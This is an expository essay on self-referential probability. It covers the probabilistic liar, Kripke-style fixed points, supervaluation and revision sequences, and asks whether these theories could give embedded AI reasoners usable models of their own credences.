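# Can theories of self-referential probability give AI systems usable models of themselves?

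## What a self-model must do, and why self-reference makes it hard

Self-referential probability, a topic in logic and formal epistemology, concerns the probabilities of sentences that mention probabilities, including their own. These probabilities are usually credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Textbook probability separates the events someone is uncertain about from the function that measures the uncertainty, so the function is never itself one of the events. People don't keep the two apart in ordinary talk. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) borrows the example of a weather forecaster who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 60%, and adds that there is a 70% probability that this figure will be 80% by tonight.

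A notion of probability is typed if it applies only to propositions that do not contain it. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, drop that restriction. In a type-free theory, a single probability predicate applies to every sentence of the language, including sentences that contain the predicate. Some sentences are then about their own probability, and a few of these conflict with principles that look harmless. These conflicts can be an engineering problem for an AI system, which may form beliefs about a world in which it is running and in which people and other systems forecast what it will do. Questions about its own credences are then among its questions about the world.

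### Reasoners that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and has no controller. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it, so she has to reason about her own mind too. An *embedded reasoner* is, like Emmy, part of the world it reasons about, and has no more computing power than that world allows.

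The best-known formal model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It weighs all computable environments against its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these environments contains it.

Emmy needs a *self-model*, which is whatever she uses to answer questions about her own credences and choices. It may simply be her ordinary way of forming beliefs, applied to herself, rather than a separate component. She needs one partly because her plans depend on her later opinions, which are events like any others. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a paper on uncertainty about mathematics, gives a short but difficult example. Someone asks you how probable it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%.

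The other reason is predictors, which are people or systems whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the reasoner's credences or choices. To model a predictor well, the reasoner has to model the predictor's model of the reasoner, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from this regress. Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent's policy as outside the world, but the agents in this paper use one joint model to predict both their observations and their own actions. The joint model helps when agents resemble one another. If two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, a copy that predicts its own move has also predicted its opponent's. The guarantee that such predictions converge on the truth requires the agent's hypotheses to include the actual universe with the agent in it, a condition that is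 hard for an agent smaller than its universe to meet.

Self-knowledge can also harm an agent's decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. Suppose it is already certain that it will take the ten. The usual way to value an option is to condition on taking it, but taking the five has probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero, and the agent can't assign the five a value. An agent that searches for proofs about its options does worse. By Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, a long enough search finds a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing. The agent therefore takes the five. The proof contains no error, and its claim about the ten is true only because the agent never takes the ten, since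 any conditional with a false antecedent is true.

### Alice and the handstand

Two stories in Campbell-Moore's thesis, which she adapts from other philosophers, isolate the part of the difficulty that concerns probability.

Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. She will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If she is 90% confident, she won't get it, but if she realizes this and drops to 10%, she will. Whatever credence she settles on, she will never consider the actual outcome more likely than not. What she ought to believe is a disputed question about rationality, but we can set out the logic without answering it.

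In the other story, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that only self-doubt stands in the way of a handstand. The student will manage it if and only if her credence that she will is at least 1/2. Unlike Alice, who has no opinion that the facts will support, the student would be right whether she was confident of success or of failure, and she has no evidence that favours either opinion.

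Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, says that cases like Alice's arise when a credence is also evidence about the proposition it concerns, and regards them as a problem for traditional Bayesian accounts of rationality. The boss acts as a simple predictor, and a monitoring system that reads Alice's credences could replace him without changing the case.

Such cases can arise by accident. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives the example of Smith, a candidate who says while campaigning that he has little credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith does not know that he will win. The election result makes his remark about itself, and nobody could discover this from its grammar. Saul Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975, when he argued that many of our ordinary assertions about truth could become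 paradoxical if the facts were unfavorable enough. To filter out the dangerous sentences in advance, we would have to know how the facts will turn out.

### How arithmetic produces π

A theorem shows that formal systems can't avoid these problems any more than an office or an election can.

We start with a language that can express whole-number arithmetic and give every sentence a code number, as Kurt Gödel did. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral that stands for the code of φ. Formulas about numbers can then also be read as formulas about sentences. Next we add a predicate H, where H(x) means that the sentence with code x has probability at least 1/2. (Campbell-Moore uses such a predicate for every rational threshold, but the one for 1/2 is enough here.) For any formula F(x) with one free variable, the *diagonal lemma* guarantees a sentence δ for which arithmetic proves δ ↔ F(⌜δ⌝). For the formula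 "not H(x)", the construction goes as follows.

1. Filling a gap in a formula is a mechanical operation on codes, so arithmetic has a function for it. If m is the code of a formula with one free variable, sub(m, n) is the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of the variable.
2. Let D(x) be the formula ¬H(sub(x, x)), and let d be its code.
3. Let π be the sentence D(d), which is ¬H(sub(d, d)).
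4. By step 1, sub(d, d) is the code of the sentence that results from putting d into D. That sentence is D(d), in other words π.
5. So arithmetic proves π ↔ ¬H(⌜π⌝).

π is provably equivalent to the statement that the probability of π is not at least 1/2, even though the construction never uses the words "this sentence" or defines anything in terms of itself. This is the *probabilistic liar*, a relative of the liar sentence, which is equivalent to its own untruth. It has the same structure as Alice's promotion. Without the negation, the same steps yield a *self-supporting sentence* η, with η ↔ H(⌜η⌝), which has the same structure as the handstand.

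The clumsy wording "not at least 1/2" is deliberate. In her 2015 paper, Campbell-Moore words π as "less than 1/2", which is equivalent as long as every sentence has a single number for its probability. The two wordings differ in theories that give some sentences only a range.

The construction used a probability predicate and enough arithmetic to describe substitution. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is more than enough. A system that can reason in general terms about what programs do already has about that much arithmetic, so a designer cannot easily remove it. Cieśliński and colleagues choose a predicate over the alternatives because they want the lemma to apply.

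### The clash between coherence and introspection

π does no damage by itself. The trouble starts with two principles that one might want any well-built reasoner to satisfy. Let p(φ) be the reasoner's credence in φ.

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the ordinary laws of probability. The argument uses only two consequences of coherence: sentences that are provably equivalent in arithmetic get the same credence, and if p(φ) = 1 then p(¬φ) = 0.

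*Introspection* is the principle that a reasoner is certain what its own credences are. If p(φ) is at least 1/2, then p(H(⌜φ⌝)) = 1. If p(φ) is below 1/2, then p(¬H(⌜φ⌝)) = 1.

Now suppose that p(π) is at least 1/2.

1. By introspection, p(H(⌜π⌝)) = 1.
2. By coherence, p(¬H(⌜π⌝)) = 0.
3. Arithmetic proves that π is equivalent to ¬H(⌜π⌝), so p(π) = 0, which is not at least 1/2.

Suppose instead that p(π) is below 1/2.

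1. By introspection, p(¬H(⌜π⌝)) = 1.
2. By the same equivalence, p(π) = 1, which is not below 1/2.

This rules out every possible credence in π. The same reasoning applied to η produces no contradiction, but it requires any credence of at least 1/2 to be exactly 1 and any credence below 1/2 to be exactly 0. The two principles therefore allow the yoga student only these two extremes, and they don't determine which one is right.

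Introspection is the obvious principle to reject. People are often unsure how confident they are, and few philosophers would be surprised if it were abandoned. The case against it is weaker for software, since a program that stores a credence in memory can presumably look it up. An engineer could easily write introspection into a specification without noticing that it was a substantive assumption.

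Cieśliński and colleagues start with a system that has the laws of finitely additive probability, some arithmetic, and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. They show that adding a single axiom makes it inconsistent: if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to the statement that it does not itself have probability 1. With the new axiom, the system can prove that this sentence lacks probability 1. It can therefore prove the sentence, so it must give the sentence probability 1. The result is somewhat weakened by the fact that an axiom counts as proved, which makes the reasoner certain of the principle as well. The proof leaves open that a reasoner might conform to the principle in every instance without being certain of it. Campbell-Moore's argument about π avoids this limitation because it concerns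 the credences themselves, but it uses both halves of introspection.

### Two ways to forbid such sentences

If π is the problem, why not use a language in which nobody can write it? Logicians have two standard ways of doing this.

One is a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no word for probability. The next has a predicate for the probabilities of bottom-level sentences, the one above that has a predicate for the probabilities of sentences on both lower levels, and so on. No sentence can mention a probability of its own level, so π cannot be expressed. Alfred Tarski answered the ordinary liar paradox in this way, and *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, describes it as the most popular response. The drawback is that one notion of probability becomes infinitely many,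 with "chance-0", "chance-1" and so on in place of "chance". No level is high enough to express a statement about all of someone's credences. The problem is worse for two reasoners who want to model each other completely, since each would have to be at a higher level than the other.

The other way is to treat probability as an operator. An operator attaches to a sentence and makes a longer one, as negation does, so "it is at least 1/2 probable that φ" always contains φ as a proper part, and no sentence is a proper part of itself. Robert Aumann and other theorists who study what agents believe about each other's beliefs take this approach, which gives them a simple account of truth. They start with a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure that represents what the agent believes there. "It is at least 1/2 probable that φ" is true at a world if the measure there gives at least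 1/2 to the set of worlds where φ is true. Evaluating the longer sentence means evaluating the shorter φ, so the process ends.

When probability is expressed by a predicate, evaluation need not end. H(⌜π⌝) is an atomic formula containing a number that stands for π, rather than π itself. Under the same rule, evaluating H(⌜π⌝) requires evaluating π, which requires evaluating H(⌜π⌝) again. The rule is now an equation that the truth values must satisfy, rather than a definition of them, and it may have no solution. Campbell-Moore proves that it has none when there are finitely many worlds, provided that arithmetic has its standard meaning in each, and none when the agents in the worlds are introspective. She leaves open whether some more exotic infinite structures have one. In the simplest case, there is a single world whose agent is certain of everything true there. "Has probability 1" then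 behaves just like "is true", which produces the ordinary liar paradox.

Despite these advantages, an operator language cannot quantify over sentences. "All tautologies have probability 1" is an axiom of the theory, but an operator language can express only its individual instances. Sometimes even a list of instances is not enough. In Campbell-Moore's example, Artemisa is certain that Chris has *some* degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1, and no list of claims about Chris's particular beliefs is equivalent to that. This limitation matters for self-models because many useful conclusions a system might draw about itself involve such quantification, for example that some of its credences about medicine are too high, or that it is still sure of everything it was sure of yesterday. One can add quantifiers over propositions to an operator language, but on the most natural reading they function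 as a truth predicate, which brings back self-reference.

The protection is also weaker than it looks. An operator language cannot prove that any sentence like π exists, but it can contain an ordinary sentence, Promotion. Once the reasoner learns about Alice's boss, it has a new premise, that Promotion holds exactly if it is not at least 1/2 probable that Promotion. Grammar cannot rule out this premise, because it is a fact about Alice's office. If the reasoner gives both sides of the equivalence the same credence, every step of the derivation for π also works for Promotion.

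One reply is that Alice should refuse to believe the equivalence. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent never believes that its own opinion on some matter is reliably wrong. Campbell-Moore answers that this reply is incomplete, because for π the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic, so refusing to believe it is not an option. If a theory has to handle π anyway, it might as well handle Alice too, and let her believe the truth about her boss.

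### Levels of computability

Even if a theory provides an acceptable assignment of probabilities, a person or program still has to compute them, and proofs that an assignment exists often give no method for doing so.

An assignment is *computable* if some program, given any sentence and margin of error, halts and outputs a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. This definition doesn't limit the program's running time, so a computable assignment may still take far more time to compute than an embedded reasoner has.

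An assignment is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses approach it, even if there is no way to know how close the current guess is. The standard example is the question of whether a given program ever halts. A second program can run it, guessing 0 (no) while it keeps running and switching to 1 (yes) if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But Alan Turing proved that no program can decide the question in general, so someone who sees a 0 after a year cannot always tell whether it is final.

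Some probability assignments are not even limit-computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that interprets arithmetic as being about the standard whole numbers. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic then has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. A formula of arithmetic that defined this assignment would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Every limit-computable assignment is definable in arithmetic, so no program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to this one. An assignment can be definable if it covers only elementary empirical sentences, but not once it extends to the whole language.

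### Five tests of usability

A theory that an AI system is going to use must be more than consistent. The five questions below set a stricter standard for comparing constructions that logicians, philosophers and computer scientists built for different purposes. The questions have no canonical source.

1. Does the self-model return a value? Asked about π or η, it might give a number, a range, or a series of numbers that never settles, and a designer can do different things with each.

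2. Can a program compute the value, or at least approximate it? A limit-computable value is of some use to a reasoner that can afford to be wrong for an unknown length of time.

3. Can the reasoner state the principle it follows, and trust it? The two can come apart from merely following it. In Cieśliński and colleagues' basic system every theorem gets probability 1, by rule. They prove that no consistent extension of the system can contain, as a theorem, the general statement that all its own theorems get probability 1. A reasoner built on such a system would obey a rule that it could not endorse.

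4. Does the value guide a choice? The agent with the two banknotes needs a sensible value for the option it is sure it will not take, and a self-model that is accurate about what the agent will do can be the very thing that takes this value away.

5. Does the value stay correct when a predictor reacts to it? Alice's boss is the hard case, since every precise credence she could hold brings about a fact on the far side of 1/2. The yoga student passes with a credence of 1 and passes equally well with a credence of 0, and only one of those gets her upside down.

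## Kripke-style fixed points, which leave some probabilities undetermined

When probability is a predicate, the rule for evaluating sentences becomes an equation that often has no solution. Kripke faced the same difficulty with truth, and in 1975 he avoided it by leaving some sentences without a truth value. He first evaluated the sentences that don't mention truth, then used the results to evaluate sentences about those sentences, and continued until no new results appeared. For example, "0 = 0" comes out true, and then so does "'0 = 0' is true". The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could only get one from itself. Campbell-Moore adapts this procedure to probability.

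### Building the fixed point

The construction starts from the possible worlds that game theorists use for operator languages. Each world w has its own measure for the reasoner's credences and a full description of the ordinary facts, those that involve neither truth nor probability. Arithmetic has its standard meaning in every world. The language has a truth predicate T(⌜φ⌝) and a probability predicate P≥(⌜φ⌝, r), which means that φ has probability at least r. The predicate H from the construction of π is the case where r is 1/2.

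A record lists the sentences marked "yes" or "no" so far at each world. Many sentences have neither mark. One round of evaluation makes a new record from the old one by the following rules.

- An ordinary atomic sentence gets a yes at w if the description of w makes it true, and otherwise a no.
- T(⌜φ⌝) gets whatever verdict φ has at w in the old record, if it has one.
- P≥(⌜φ⌝, r) gets a yes at w if the worlds where φ has a yes have a total measure of at least r, according to the measure at w. It gets a no if the worlds where φ has a no have a total measure of more than 1 − r.
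- "φ or ψ" gets a yes if at least one side does, and a no if both sides get a no. Negation swaps yes and no.
- "Some number has property F" gets a yes if some instance does, and a no if every instance gets a no.

The rules for "or", "not" and "some" make up the *strong Kleene* scheme, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. The probability rule uses the threshold 1 − r to allow for worlds where a sentence has no verdict yet. Suppose that three worlds have measure 1/3 each, and that φ has a yes at one, a no at another and no verdict at the third. A verdict at the third world would make the probability of φ either 1/3 or 2/3. "At least 0.3" therefore gets a yes and "at least 0.7" gets a no, while "at least 0.5" gets no verdict yet.

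These rules require certain verdicts to be present in the old record, and never require any to be absent. Adding verdicts to the old record therefore never removes any from the new one. The starting record is empty, so the record after round 1 contains it. Applying the rules to both shows that the record after round 2 contains the record after round 1. The same argument covers every later round, so the process never withdraws a verdict. After all the finite rounds, we can pool their verdicts into one record and continue from there. The worlds and sentences form a fixed set, so at some stage there is nothing left to add. The record at that stage is a fixed point, and it is the *least* one because every other fixed point contains it.

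No sentence gets both a yes and a no at the same world. For P≥(⌜φ⌝, r) to get both, the worlds where φ gets a yes would need measure at least r, and the worlds where φ gets a no would need measure greater than 1 − r. This is impossible because the two measures would add up to more than 1.

A fixed point gives each sentence a lower and an upper value. The lower value is the measure of the worlds where the sentence is evaluated as true, and the upper value is 1 minus the measure of the worlds where it is evaluated as false. The sentence has an ordinary probability if the two values are equal, and otherwise has only a range.

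### A coin toss, round by round

Suppose a fair coin has landed and the reasoner has not seen the result. There are two worlds, heads and tails, and the measure at each world assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two.

In round 1, Heads gets a yes at the heads world and a no at the tails world. "The probability of Heads is at least 1/2" gets no verdict, because the starting record has no verdicts on Heads. It gets a yes at both worlds in round 2, since the world with a yes for Heads has measure 1/2. In round 3, "it is certain that the probability of Heads is at least 1/2" gets a yes.

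π is the sentence ¬P≥(⌜π⌝, 1/2). By the rules, π gets a yes only if the worlds where it already has a no have measure above 1/2. It gets a no only if the worlds where it already has a yes have measure at least 1/2. At the start it has no verdict anywhere, so neither condition holds in round 1, and the record on π is just as empty going into round 2. This never changes, so π keeps a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1.

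The table adds the self-supporting sentence η and some sentences built from the liar, λ.

| Sentence | At heads | At tails | Round | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | yes | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| The probability of Heads is at least 1/2 | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| It is certain that the probability of Heads is at least 1/2 | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Heads or λ | yes | none | 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| π | none | none | never | 0 to 1 |
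| η | none | none | never | 0 to 1 |
| λ or not λ | none | none | never | 0 to 1 |

Campbell-Moore proves that every sentence an operator language can express is settled as true or false after finitely many rounds, with the same result as in the operator account. The number of rounds depends on how deeply the sentence nests one probability inside another. In the coin structure, however, some probabilities can only be given as ranges, because the structure has only finitely many worlds and so cannot make every sentence true or false.

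Although π and η have the same range, they behave differently in other fixed points. If we start with a yes for η at both worlds instead of an empty record, each round reproduces the yes, and we reach a consistent fixed point where η has probability 1. Starting with a no also leads to a consistent fixed point. This can't happen for π, because the measures at the two worlds are identical. π would therefore need the same verdict at both, and either verdict would produce the opposite one in the next round.

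Kripke's theory of truth has both kinds of sentence too. In *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Cain and Damnjanovic (1991) describe it as well known that some sentences are neither paradoxical nor grounded. A sentence is grounded if it gets a truth value in the least fixed point. A designer who wanted a value for η could choose a larger fixed point, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one that makes the yoga student confident over one that makes her despair.

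### The price in logic

"λ or not λ" is a tautology, so coherence requires it to have probability 1. But in the strong Kleene scheme, a disjunction is true only if one of its halves is, and neither λ nor "not λ" ever gets a truth value. The probability range of "λ or not λ" is therefore 0 to 1, the same as that of the contradiction "λ and not λ". Campbell-Moore shows that the lower values still obey the laws of probability for Kleene's weaker logic, in which "λ or not λ" is not a law. The reasoner's credences thus follow consistent rules, but they no longer fit software that treats tautologies as certain.

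Her official semantics keeps classical logic outside the predicates T and P≥, though not inside them. It *closes off* the fixed point by counting a T or P≥ claim as false wherever the fixed point does not make it true, so every sentence is either true or false at each world.

P≥(⌜π⌝, 1/2) has no yes in the least fixed point, so it counts as false and its negation, π, is true. Oddly, T(⌜π⌝) is still false, and the reasoner's range for π still runs from 0 to 1. The wording of π now matters. A sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is *less than* 1/2" is false, because that claim has no yes either.

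This approach leaves some probabilities undetermined, but the values it gives can satisfy a form of countable additivity. If the measures at the worlds are countably additive, the lower value of "some number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the lower values of "0 has F, or 1 does, or … or n does", and the same holds for the upper values. Campbell-Moore points out that two rival theories, which assign each sentence a single probability, violate this principle badly.

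### Sets of probability functions

A second construction of Campbell-Moore's restores the tautologies. It replaces the strong Kleene scheme with a *supervaluational* one, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of completing the unfinished record. "λ or not λ" is true on every such completion, so it has probability 1 even though neither λ nor its negation is ever counted as true.

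The reasoner's state is now a set of probability functions, which formal epistemologists call an imprecise credal state. Each function in the set is coherent, and at a fixed point each is best according to some function in the set, possibly a different one.

π illustrates why a set can succeed where a single function fails. A function that gives π probability 1 makes π false, and from that standpoint the best credence in π is 0. A function that gives π probability 0 makes it true, and from there the best credence is 1. Neither function recommends itself, but in a set that contains both, each recommends the other.

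Campbell-Moore sees this as a new argument for imprecise credences, since a reasoner with a single precise function has no such direct way to extend the semantics to sentences like π. The drawback is that the value of a disjunction no longer depends only on the values of its parts, and reaching a verdict requires checking every acceptable completion. *An Order-Theoretic Approach to Kripkean Theories of Probability and Truth* outlines a general framework that covers both schemes and others, but it leaves several philosophical questions open.

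### Introspection with a truth predicate

The reasoner in the coin example has the same credences at both worlds, so it satisfies introspection completely in an operator language. When probability is expressed by a predicate instead, half of the principle fails. In the closed-off model, it is false that π has probability at least 1/2. Introspection would then require the reasoner to be certain that this is false, which means being certain of π, but π has only a range of probabilities.

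Campbell-Moore's repair is to let the principle apply only where the truth predicate does:

- If T(⌜P≥(⌜φ⌝, r)⌝), then P≥(⌜φ⌝, r) has probability 1.
- If T(⌜¬P≥(⌜φ⌝, r)⌝), then ¬P≥(⌜φ⌝, r) has probability 1.

For ordinary sentences nothing changes. For π with r = 1/2, the second principle requires nothing, because T(⌜π⌝) is false. Stated in terms of ranges, the principles require the reasoner to be certain that its credence is at least r if the whole range is at or above r, and certain that its credence is not at least r if the whole range is below r. If r falls inside the range, neither principle applies.

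Restating the principles this way has an independent motivation in Johannes Stern's work on predicates for necessity. He argues that the truth predicate should handle moves between a sentence and its quoted name, and that principles about necessity should not. Campbell-Moore adds a theorem in support. For any set of worlds with measures, the restated principles hold in all its fixed points, whatever the ordinary facts are, exactly when the reasoner there is introspective, meaning roughly that it is certain of its own measure. She also shows that an operator plus a truth predicate can replace the probability predicate, if one reads "the probability of φ" as "the probability that φ is true". This fits the idea that the trouble with π comes from truth.

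The repair makes introspection consistent with the laws of probability in their Kleene form, but it still limits what the reasoner can be certain of about its own probabilities. A program could store 0 and 1 as the ends of its range for π, look them up, and report that π does not have probability at least 1/2. But that report is π itself, so the reasoner can't be certain of it.

### A proof rule with infinitely many premises

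A reasoner would normally use the theory through axioms rather than by inspecting worlds. The axiom system in Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper contains Peano arithmetic, Solomon Feferman's axioms for Kripkean truth, axioms that connect truth with probability, and laws of probability adapted to the weaker logic. Under one rule, if the system proves that ψ is true whenever φ is, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. All the system's theorems hold in every closed-off model that comes from a consistent fixed point.

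For the converse, that everything which holds in all those models is provable, she needs the *ω-rule*, which lets us conclude that every number has F from the premises that 0 has F, that 1 has F, that 2 has F, and so on. She needs it because all the worlds interpret arithmetic as being about the standard whole numbers, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no axioms that a program can list prove every truth about those numbers. A general claim may be true, and each of its instances provable by a short calculation, while the claim itself has no proof. The ω-rule makes such claims provable, but nobody can write out a proof with infinitely many premises, and no program can check one. A program can still use the system without the rule. Everything it proves will then hold in all the models, but it won't be able to prove everything that does.

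### How far from computable the fixed point is

Logicians know exactly how uncomputable Kripke's theory of truth is. *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (Speranski 2017) surveys the results, beginning with John Burgess's proof that the least fixed point under the strong Kleene scheme is Π¹₁-complete. A set of numbers is Π¹₁ if a formula of the form "for every set X of whole numbers, …" defines it, where the rest of the formula quantifies only over numbers. It is Π¹₁-*complete* if, in addition, a program can translate any question about whether a number belongs to another Π¹₁ set into a question about whether a number belongs to this one. The set of arithmetical truths is not limit-computable, and the least fixed point is harder still, since even a machine that could look up the answer to every arithmetical question could not decide it.

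The difficulty comes partly from the number of rounds. "'0 = 0' is true" takes one more round than "0 = 0", and each further "is true" adds another. The claim that all the sentences in this series are true can be settled only after every finite round. Continuing in this way, for every transfinite sequence of rounds that a program can describe, Speranski finds a sentence that needs at least that many. The process stops at ω₁^CK, the first ordinal that no program can describe. Meadows gives a direct proof of this in *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*.

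The supervaluational scheme restores the tautologies, but it is computationally harder than strong Kleene evaluation from the outset. Its least fixed points are also Π¹₁-complete for the main versions that Burgess studied, but Speranski shows that every level after the empty one is already Π¹₁-hard, meaning at least as hard as any Π¹₁ set. Strong Kleene evaluation reaches that complexity only at its least fixed point.

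Speranski's survey covers only truth, but its lower bound applies to probability too. Campbell-Moore's language contains the truth predicate with the same rules, so it includes his hard sentences and evaluates them the same way. A program that computed her probabilities would therefore solve the problem for truth. Conversely, she proves that if the ordinary facts are the same at every world, her least fixed point translates into Kripke's, so the two are equally complex. In that case every sentence has probability 0, 1 or the range from 0 to 1. The lower value is then always 0 or 1, so a program that could approximate it to within 1/4 could compute it exactly. This also rules out limit-computability.

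Not all of this comes from self-reference. Round 1 already determines whether each sentence of arithmetic is true, which no program can do. *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic* observes that even logics without sentences like π tend to be far from decidable once they combine probability with quantifiers over anything except real numbers.

### What a designer could use

The first test is whether the self-model returns a value, and here it returns a range. For "Heads or λ", the range of 1/2 to 1 is informative. A system that values bets at the lower end would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if that sentence is true. The same system would pay nothing for a ticket on π or for a ticket against it. Under the strong Kleene scheme, it would also pay nothing for a ticket that wins whether or not π is true, which is hard to defend. Under the supervaluational scheme,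 it would pay the full dollar for that ticket.

A range from 0 to 1 is probably more useful as a warning than as a number. A system that sees it could decline to act on the sentence or pass the question to a person. But the system must know that the range really is 0 to 1, so the value of the first test depends on the second, computability.

Even if the designer drops quantifiers and keeps only sentences that a program can evaluate by calculation, no general method can identify the undetermined sentences. For any computer program, there is a list of sentences S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₖ is equivalent to "the program has halted within k steps, or Sₖ₊₁ has probability 1". If the program halts at step n, then Sₙ is settled as true in round 1, Sₙ₋₁ in round 2, and S₀ in round n + 1. If it never halts, none of these sentences is ever settled, and S₀ keeps the range from 0 to 1. A general method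 for telling whether S₀ is undetermined would therefore solve the halting problem.

A program can run the rounds for as long as its resources allow and answer "yes", "no" or "not settled yet". Because the process never withdraws a verdict, every yes and no is final, a guarantee that few approximate methods offer. "Not settled yet" is accurate but weaker than "undetermined". For some sentences, the program can give the stronger answer. The evaluation of π depends only on π, and a program that traces these dependencies can detect such a loop and report that no verdict will ever come. Nobody has established that loops of this kind account for most of the self-reference a deployed system meets, but they may well do so, in which case "undetermined" would be useful output despite the general result.

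The theory does worse on the third test, whether the reasoner can state and trust the principle it follows. "π is neither true nor false" is correct in the closed-off model, but the reasoner's credence in it also has the range from 0 to 1. The axioms prove "λ or not λ" but do not give it probability 1. They even prove both λ and that λ is not true. Unlike a reasoner built on the system of Cieśliński and colleagues, one that used Campbell-Moore's axioms would prove things it could not be confident of.

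The construction is incomplete as a guide to choice, which is the fourth test. The agent with the two banknotes needs the value of an option given that it takes that option, but Campbell-Moore deliberately leaves conditional probabilities out of her semantics. The usual definition, the probability of both sentences divided by the probability of the condition, can give the wrong result when a sentence is about credences. Before the reasoner sees the coin, it is certain that its credence in Heads is 1/2, so the definition gives probability 0 to its being certain of Heads, given Heads. Yet if it looks and sees heads, it will be certain of Heads, and certain that it is certain.

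The fifth test involves a predictor. The construction extends easily to several reasoners, with one probability predicate for each, so two systems can have credences about each other's credences without either having to be at a higher level. It has more trouble with Alice's case. Her promotion is an ordinary fact, so it is settled in every world from round 1, and her credence in it is a single number. If she is introspective and certain of her boss's rule, then all the worlds she considers possible agree about her credence and therefore about the promotion. Her credence must then be 0 or 1, but the rule makes either one wrong, so no set of worlds fits her.

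A designer could instead treat "Alice gets the promotion" as shorthand for a sentence that contains the probability predicate, as π does. Alice's credence would then be the range from 0 to 1, and whether she gets the job would depend on how the boss's rule is worded. She is promoted if he promotes anyone whose credence is *not at least* 1/2, but not if he promotes only those whose credence is *below* 1/2. These rules are equivalent when her credence is a single number.

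## Revision sequences, which keep classical probability but do not settle

Kripke's procedure never gives π a truth value. Revision theory gives every sentence one from the start, by guessing if necessary, and then keeps correcting the guesses. For sentences such as λ and π, the corrections never stop. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently devised the theory to explain truth and published it in 1982. Every stage of revision obeys classical logic, so "λ or not λ" is always true, and credences can be single numbers that obey the ordinary laws of probability.

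### Guess, evaluate, repeat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) presents the theory as a model of the reasoning that makes the liar a paradox. We first guess which sentences are true and list them. We then read "is true" as "is on the list" and evaluate every sentence by the classical rules. The sentences that come out true make up the next list. The liar sentence λ is equivalent to its own untruth, so if it is off the list, it comes out true and goes onto the next one. It then comes out false and is left off the list after that. A sentence equivalent to its own truth stays wherever the guess put it.

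A further rule is needed to turn a sentence's truth values across stages into probabilities. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, defines the probability of φ at stage n as a relative frequency, the fraction of stages from 0 to n − 1 at which φ was true.

Suppose the initial guess puts the probability of π below 1/2. Then π is true at stage 0, and the sequence continues as follows.

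| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | true | false | false | true | false | true | false | true |
| Frequency of truth so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 |

π is true at a stage if its frequency of truth over the earlier stages is below 1/2, and false otherwise. After stage 0 the frequency is 1, so π is false at stage 1. That lowers the frequency to 1/2, so π is false again at stage 2, and the frequency falls to 1/3. From then on π alternates between true and false, and the frequency returns to exactly 1/2 before falling again. The falls get smaller (to 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and so on), so the frequency tends to 1/2, as it does from any other initial guess.

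*Limits in the Revision Theory* (Campbell-Moore, 2019) gives the example of a sentence equivalent to the denial that its own probability exceeds 0.2. The frequency with which this sentence is true tends to 0.2, because the threshold determines the limit.

The self-supporting sentence η never changes truth value, and the initial guess alone determines which value it has. If the guess gives η a probability of at least 1/2, η is true at stage 0, so its frequency is 1 and it is true at every later stage. If the guess is lower, η is false at every stage and its frequency stays at 0.

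### What is wrong with 1/2

The value 1/2 does not work as a reasoner's credence in π. A reasoner that knows its credence is exactly 1/2 can work out that π is false, because π is true only if that credence is below 1/2. The value 1/2 is how often π is true over the whole revision process, and at each stage π is either true or false.

The frequencies of other sentences show where introspection fails. "The probability of π is at least 1/2" is true exactly when π is false, so its frequency also tends to 1/2. "The probability of π is between 0.49 and 0.51" is true at every stage after a certain point, so its frequency tends to 1, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 1/2. A reasoner with these limits as its credences would be certain that its credence in π was within any given positive distance of 1/2, but would assign only probability 1/2 to its being at least 1/2. Its credences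 would be coherent, and introspection would fail only at the threshold of exactly 1/2.

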